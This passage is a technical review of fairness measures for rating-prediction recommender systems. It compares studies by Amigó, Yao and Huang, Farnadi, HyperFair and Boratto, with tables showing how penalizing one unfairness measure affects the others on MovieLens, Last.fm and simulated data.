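*RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022) explains why it is hard in practice to start from the harm. A number meant to measure a stated harm may lack construct validity, meaning it may not capture that harm. Underestimation unfairness fails that test on Model 3. The paper adds that teams may feel rushed to choose some measure and move on, and that teams within one company may end up using conflicting measures. An existing decision tree for choosing a fairness measure was designed for yes-or-no classification, and it assumes knowledge of policy and ethics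 that many engineers lack. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) notes a similar lack of guidance for ranked lists.

Reporting every measure is not a good alternative. Rampisela and colleagues write that researchers have used more than 30 measures of fairness in recommender systems, and they advise against using multiple measures that lead to the same conclusions. In the example, the F-statistic ranks the four models in the same order as value unfairness does.

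### Fitting the measures into one framework

Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, tried to replace the scattered measures with one adjustable framework. They classify existing measures along five dimensions:

- what the system distributes (exposure, or exposure that is useful to someone);
- whether the measure concerns users or items;
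- whether it compares two groups, many groups or individuals;
- whether users see ratings, a set of items or a ranked list;
- what counts as a fair distribution.

They place Yao and Huang's four error measures among those that concern usefulness to users and apply only when users see ratings.

The framework uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the groups' shares of the benefit with target shares. The target shares can be equal, proportional to group size, or proportional to the number of useful items for each group. To check whether a system steers certain users toward certain items, the framework uses mutual information, which is zero when user groups and item groups are unrelated. The combinations produce 18 measures.

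The framework can't use rating predictions directly, because it requires a measure of how much exposure each prediction gives an item. With the cutoff of 4 stars, model 1 gives all its exposure to the women, and model 2 gives half to each group. If the target is equal shares, the divergence is 0.69 for model 1 and zero for model 2. If the target is based on usefulness, and a film counts as 0.9 for someone who would rate it 4 or more and 0.1 for anyone else, the women's share of the target is 83%. The divergence is then 0.18 for model 1 and 0.29 for model 2. The ranking still reverses with the choice of target, so the framework doesn't remove the disagreement, but it has the advantage of making the cause explicit.

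Converting ratings to exposure also loses information. Models 1 and 4 recommend the same films, so they get the same scores. Model 3 recommends nothing, so its shares are undefined. If the site instead ranked the films for each person, models 1, 3 and 4 would all produce the same rankings, and no measure based on those rankings could show that model 3's ratings are a star too low.

Amigó and colleagues also tested whether improving one measure necessarily worsens others. They compared six recommendation methods and three reference systems on about 608,000 Netflix ratings and on data from CiteULike, a site where researchers saved academic papers. One reference system recommended items at random, another recommended the most popular items, and the third ranked items by their known usefulness. Amigó and colleagues could not conclude that there was a trade-off between the measures.

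Two of the measures compare the distribution of useful recommendations across user groups with a fixed target. One target is equal shares, and the other is shares proportional to usefulness. In the published scores, these two measures rank the nine systems in exactly opposite orders on CiteULike. On Netflix, the orders are also opposite except for the two systems that score worst on equal shares. The neural network NeuMF has the best Netflix score for equal shares (0.000) and the worst for proportional shares (0.275). Because both measures use the same distribution, a system that moves closer to one target tends to move away from the other.

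## What happened in experiments when one measure was reduced

Researchers can also train a predictor to reduce one measure and then check the others. They usually add the measure to the quantity that the model is trained to minimize, which also includes prediction error. Yao and Huang did this for each of their measures in turn, first on simulated course ratings and then on MovieLens 1M.

### Simulated students and courses

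The simulation has 400 students and 300 courses. Some courses appeal mostly to women, some mostly to men, and the rest are science courses, which appeal only to students who enjoy science. A student gives a course +1 or −1. The chance of +1 is 0.8 if the course appeals to that kind of student and 0.2 if it doesn't. In the most unbalanced setting, the students differ both in number and in how likely they are to rate each kind of course:

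| Kind of student | Share of students | Rates a women's course | Rates a science course | Rates a men's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy science | 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy science | 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy science | 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy science | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the balanced setting, each kind makes up a quarter of the students, and every student rates any given course with probability 0.4. For each course a student had not rated, Yao and Huang compared the prediction with the student's expected rating, which is +0.6 if the course appeals to the student and −0.6 otherwise.

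Ordinary matrix factorization, with no fairness penalty, was first trained in four settings. The squared error and all four measures based on signed errors were lowest in the balanced setting, higher when only the rating probabilities were skewed, higher again when only the student population was skewed, and highest when both were. Part of the increase may come from having less data, because the skewed probabilities average 0.3 instead of 0.4 if the three kinds of course are equally common.

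By contrast, the predicted-rating gap rose sharply with skewed rating probabilities but seemed unaffected by a skewed population. Under the same assumption about courses, perfect predictions would have a gap of zero in the balanced setting, 0.04 with skewed rating probabilities and 0.24 with a skewed population. So the gap hardly changed with the skew that made women's and men's real preferences differ most.

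### Adding each penalty in turn

Yao and Huang then added one penalty at a time in the most unbalanced setting, giving it the same weight as the prediction error. These are the averages over three simulated data sets:

| Penalty on | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Predicted-rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
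| Absolute unfairness | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Predicted-rating gap | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

Penalizing value unfairness cut it by 62% and cut the squared error by 59%. A penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but the ordinary model here was so poor that it left a lot of room for improvement. Its squared error was 0.317, and a model that predicted zero for every student and course would have a squared error of 0.6², or 0.36. The zero model would also have a predicted-rating gap of zero, but its value unfairness would be about 1.08.

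The value penalty probably helped because it uses the students' gender, which ordinary matrix factorization does not. The penalty pushes the difference between women's and men's predictions for each course toward the difference in their actual ratings. Gender strongly predicts ratings in this simulation because women and men have opposite expected ratings for two of the three kinds of course. The penalty should improve accuracy less where gender is a weaker predictor of taste.

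Penalizing one of the error measures usually reduced the others. The exception was the penalty on absolute unfairness, which raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135. It also reduced absolute unfairness less than the penalties on value and overestimation unfairness did. Yao and Huang write that the value penalty reduced under- and overestimation unfairness more than penalizing them directly. Their results support this for overestimation (0.199 against 0.228) but not for underestimation (0.063 against 0.060).

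They also suggest that practitioners could penalize over- and underestimation together. The two scores add up to value unfairness, so this would be the same as the value penalty, apart from the smoothing used in training.

### Why the predicted-rating gap fell only partway

Penalizing the gap in predicted ratings between groups reduced it from 0.362 to 0.251, but value unfairness rose from 0.649 to 0.697 and squared error rose slightly. Perfect predictions would have a gap of about 0.29, so the penalty made the gap too small. Penalizing value unfairness instead gave a gap of 0.324, which is closer to 0.29.

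The penalty did not close the gap because it applies only to the ratings used in training. The published probabilities imply that men's average rating was only about 0.12 higher than women's among the courses students had rated, compared with 0.29 among unrated courses. Students mostly rate courses that appeal to them, so their ratings make the groups look more alike than they are. Once the model had closed the gap of about 0.12 in the training data, the penalty had no further effect. The gap on the unrated courses fell by 0.11, about the same amount.

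### Smaller gains on film ratings

For MovieLens, Yao and Huang used their five-genre subset and averaged the results over five random splits:

| Penalty on | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Predicted-rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.036 |
| Value unfairness | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0.887 | 0.235 | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.023 |
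| Underestimation unfairness | 0.888 | 0.233 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0.885 | 0.234 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Predicted-rating gap | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.010 |

Each penalty reduced its own measure. The predicted-rating gap fell by 72%, while the four error measures fell by only 2% to 5%. Accuracy stayed the same.

The gap is easy to close because the model only has to move one group's predictions by a few hundredths of a star. Reducing value unfairness requires a different adjustment for each film, and many films have few ratings from women. Much of the 0.234 may also be due to chance, which no penalty in training can remove. The smoothed penalty was also weak. If the groups' errors differed by 0.234 stars on every film, the penalty would add only 0.055 to the quantity being minimized, compared with a squared error of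 nearly 0.9. Yao and Huang did not report results with a stronger penalty.

Penalizing underestimation unfairness raised the gap between women's and men's average predicted ratings from 0.036 to 0.058, while penalizing overestimation unfairness lowered it to 0.015. Women's actual ratings in these genres are about 0.06 stars higher than men's on average, so the model with the largest predicted gap came closest to the real difference.

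### Two reruns of the same penalties

Two other teams ran Yao and Huang's models on nearly the same data. Farnadi and colleagues trained them for 100 rounds, and *HyperFair* reports results after 500 rounds. The table shows Yao and Huang's squared errors converted to RMSE.

| Study | Penalty on | RMSE | Value unfairness | Predicted-rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and Huang | Nothing | 0.942 | 0.234 | 0.036 |
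| | Value unfairness | 0.941 | 0.223 | 0.041 |
| | Predicted-rating gap | 0.942 | 0.236 | 0.010 |
| Farnadi and colleagues | Nothing | 0.944 | 0.395 | 0.084 |
| | Value unfairness | 0.948 | 0.390 | 0.131 |
| | Predicted-rating gap | 0.945 | 0.396 | 0.083 |
| *HyperFair* | Nothing | 0.945 | 0.349 | 0.037 |
| | Value unfairness | 0.950 | 0.343 | 0.045 |
| | Predicted-rating gap | 0.945 | 0.351 | 0.011 |

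In all three studies, penalizing value unfairness reduced it by 0.005 to 0.011 and raised the predicted-rating gap. Penalizing the gap raised value unfairness by 0.001 or 0.002. The direction is consistent, but the changes in value unfairness are tiny. In *HyperFair*, value unfairness varied by about 0.006 between test sets, which is as much as the penalty reduced it.

*HyperFair* suggests that the two measures may conflict. The lower bound on their sum does not force a conflict here, because the scores are well above it. A more likely reason is that the ordinary model understates the real difference between women's and men's ratings, so correcting its errors widens the gap. This fits the results of Yao and Huang and of *HyperFair*, but not those of Farnadi and colleagues, whose ordinary model already had a gap larger than 0.06.

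*HyperFair* also tests two rules in its own recommender. One brings the groups' average predictions closer together, and it reduced the gap from 0.027 to 0.022 but raised RMSE from 0.931 to 0.945. The other targets value unfairness but left it almost unchanged (0.330 before and 0.333 after). Value unfairness is harder to target because it depends on actual ratings, which the system does not have when it makes a prediction. The rule instead estimates them with each group's average rating of each film in the training data, and *HyperFair* suggests that the quality of these estimates may have caused the poor results.

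Farnadi and colleagues used rules that pull women's and men's average ratings toward each other for every film and genre. In one model, the rules reduced the gap from 0.224 to 0.159 and the overall error (RMSE) from 0.922 to 0.908, but value unfairness rose slightly, from 0.354 to 0.358.

### Eight published methods under one procedure

These experiments all penalize measures in similar ways. Boratto and colleagues compared a wider range of methods for reducing unfairness to users. They found 15 in leading conferences and journals and contacted researchers when the code was missing or incomplete, but could get only 8 to work. They tested the five that apply to rating prediction on MovieLens 1M and on their small Last.fm data set, dividing users by gender and then by age.

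They measured the RMSE gap and the KS distance before and after applying each method. The table shows some of the results, with the RMSE gap as a positive number:

| Method | Data and groups | RMSE | RMSE gap | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching (Kamishima and colleagues) | MovieLens, gender | 0.863 → 0.870 | 0.029 → 0.046 | 0.056 → 0.032 |
| | MovieLens, age | 0.863 → 0.872 | 0.039 → 0.031 | 0.084 → 0.018 |
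| | Last.fm, gender | 1.172 → 1.179 | 0.014 → 0.029 | 0.067 → 0.029 |
| | Last.fm, age | 1.172 → 1.183 | 0.045 → 0.065 | 0.124 → 0.047 |
| Constant shift for each group (Ashokan and Haas) | MovieLens, gender | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.030 → 0.029 | 0.056 → 0.034 |
| | MovieLens, age | 0.867 → 0.871 | 0.041 → 0.048 | 0.074 → 0.026 |
| Balanced training data | MovieLens, gender | 0.881 → 0.894 | 0.032 → 0.023 | 0.052 → 0.051 |
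| | MovieLens, age | 0.881 → 0.886 | 0.042 → 0.045 | 0.073 → 0.081 |
| Invented users (Rastegarpanah and colleagues) | MovieLens, gender | 0.894 → 0.890 | 0.034 → 0.034 | 0.035 → 0.033 |
| | Last.fm, gender | 1.490 → 1.189 | 0.145 → 0.029 | 0.036 → 0.114 |

The full results cover 13 combinations of method and model in four settings, or 52 comparisons. Both measures fell in only 8 of them. In 24, one fell and the other rose, and in 14 both rose. In the other 6, one of the measures did not change. Many of the changes are only a few thousandths. The comparisons are also not independent, because some of the combinations use nearly identical methods.

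### Why the two measures moved apart

Distribution matching reduced the KS distance in all four settings, as intended, but the RMSE gap widened in three. On MovieLens, assuming women supply a quarter of the ratings, the men's RMSE rose from an estimated 0.856 to 0.858, and the women's from 0.885 to 0.904. Accuracy fell much more for women, who already had the worse predictions.

When Boratto and colleagues divided the same users by age, the RMSE gap shrank through levelling down. The overall RMSE rose by 0.009 and the gap fell by only 0.008, so the error must have risen in both age groups. It rose more for people aged 35 and over, the smaller group, whose predictions had been more accurate.

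The smaller group's error may have risen more in both cases because the method uses separate vectors for each group, and a smaller group provides less data for its vectors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger group's error rose more on Last.fm.

In *Fairness metrics and bias mitigation strategies for rating predictions* (2021), Ashokan and Haas proposed two corrections that adjust a model's predictions after training. The value-based correction adds back each group's average training error. It barely changed the gender gap in Boratto and colleagues' tests on MovieLens. The parity-based correction shifts predictions by the difference between the two groups' average predicted ratings. Ashokan and Haas tested both corrections with two models on simulated data and MovieLens 1M. They measured fairness with the Theil index and a related measure of how unequally errors are spread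 across users, and found that the corrections sometimes reduced RMSE and MAE.

Boratto and colleagues measured the corrections by RMSE gap and KS distance. The parity-based correction reduced the KS distance in all eight tests, and by more than a third in seven of them. The RMSE gap rose in six tests and fell by only 0.001 in the other two. Shifting all of a group's predictions by the same amount brings the two groups' distributions closer, but it cannot make predictions more accurate for individuals.

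For all four models tested on MovieLens, balancing the training data narrowed the RMSE gap between women and men but widened the gap between age groups. Balancing removes ratings from the group that has more of them. For gender, that group was men, who had smaller errors, so removing their data narrowed the gap. For age, it was people under 35, who had larger errors. The method relies on the minority being worse served, which was true here only for gender on MovieLens.

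The method with invented users had its largest effect on Last.fm, where it reduced the RMSE gap between genders from 0.145 to 0.029. The model had been less accurate than one that ignores personal taste (an RMSE of 1.490 against 1.239), so the method mostly corrected a poor model. On MovieLens, where the model worked reasonably well, the gender gap did not change.

The KS distance on Last.fm tripled, from 0.036 to 0.114, perhaps because the repaired model's predictions varied less. Suppose women's and men's predictions are normally distributed and their averages differ by 0.1 stars. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 star, the KS distance is 0.04. If both have a standard deviation of 0.35 stars, the KS distance is 0.11, although the predicted-rating gap is the same. A model whose predictions vary widely can therefore have a low KS distance even when the groups' average predictions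 differ.

The fifth method, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, gave a similar result. It filters the user vectors until a second model can no longer predict a user's gender or age from them. On Last.fm, the RMSE gap between genders fell from 0.151 to 0.038 and RMSE fell from 1.609 to 1.283, but the KS distance stayed at 0.113.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments usually test a new method on fewer measures. *Improving Group Fairness in Tensor Completion via Imbalance Mitigating Entity Augmentation* (2025) compares several penalties on listening records, exam scores and crime counts, all with an extra dimension, such as the time when someone listened to an artist. One penalizes the gap in MAE, another the gap in average predictions, and a third any statistical dependence between the vectors and the group.

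The paper's own method, STAFF, creates an artificial copy of each user and gives the copy more data, partly estimated from similar users in both groups. During training, it keeps each real user's vector close to the copy's. On the exam scores of 3,248 students, grouped by whether they had a disability, STAFF had an MSE of 0.0242 and an MAE gap of 0.0037. Penalizing the MAE gap directly gave an MSE of 0.0380 and a gap of 0.0082. According to the paper, STAFF narrowed the gap by reducing both groups' errors, while the competing methods narrowed it by increasing both. Adding data can therefore avoid the levelling down that penalties can cause. The paper scores the methods only on MSE and the MAE gap, so the effect on other measures is unclear.

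dos Santos and Comarela (2026), in *RecSys-Fairness*, tested a method for reducing group unfairness on MovieLens, with users grouped by activity, gender and age. It reduced a group-unfairness score by up to 65.57% without significantly raising RMSE. If the score is a variance of group errors, like the one used by Rastegarpanah and colleagues, such a reduction would shrink the difference between two groups by only about 41%, because the variance depends on the square of the difference.

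### Small data, few models and two groups

Most of the evidence on film ratings comes from MovieLens 1M. Yao and Huang, Farnadi and colleagues and *HyperFair* all used roughly the same 3,000 of its users, so their agreement shows that the results are repeatable on those users, but not that they would hold for other people or other kinds of item. The simulation doesn't have this limitation, but its students' tastes depend far more on gender than film ratings do.

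The Last.fm data set is much smaller, with only about 113 women. None of its 13 RMSE gaps between age groups was statistically significant before Boratto and colleagues applied the methods, but seven were significant afterwards. The changes in the table for this data set could therefore be partly due to chance. Boratto and colleagues left out a larger Last.fm data set because some of the methods needed too much computing power.

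Boratto and colleagues also tested each method only on the models its inventors had used, because transferring a method to another model often required major changes. For example, they tested distribution matching with only one form of matrix factorization. Differences between the methods' results may therefore come from the models. The researchers could not conclude that any method was better than another. Each result also depends on how they set the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

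Many of the methods work only for two groups, so Boratto and colleagues merged the seven age brackets in MovieLens into people under 35 and people 35 and over. Merging can hide large differences between brackets. If half the ratings from people under 35 come from a bracket with an MSE of 0.6 and half from one with an MSE of 1.0, their combined MSE is 0.8. If people 35 and over also have an MSE of 0.8, the gap is zero. A method could then raise the MSE of the worse young bracket without changing the gap, as long as the MSE of the other young bracket fell by the same amount.

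Few studies compare different families of measures. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* lists six studies up to 2022 that measured the predicted-rating gap and three that used the KS distance, all by Kamishima's team. No study appears in both lists. Boratto and colleagues did not measure value unfairness, while Yao and Huang, Farnadi and colleagues, and *HyperFair* did not measure the RMSE gap between groups. These experiments show that reducing value unfairness can increase the predicted-rating gap and that reducing the KS distance can increase the RMSE gap, but none of them tested how reducing value unfairness affects the RMSE gap.
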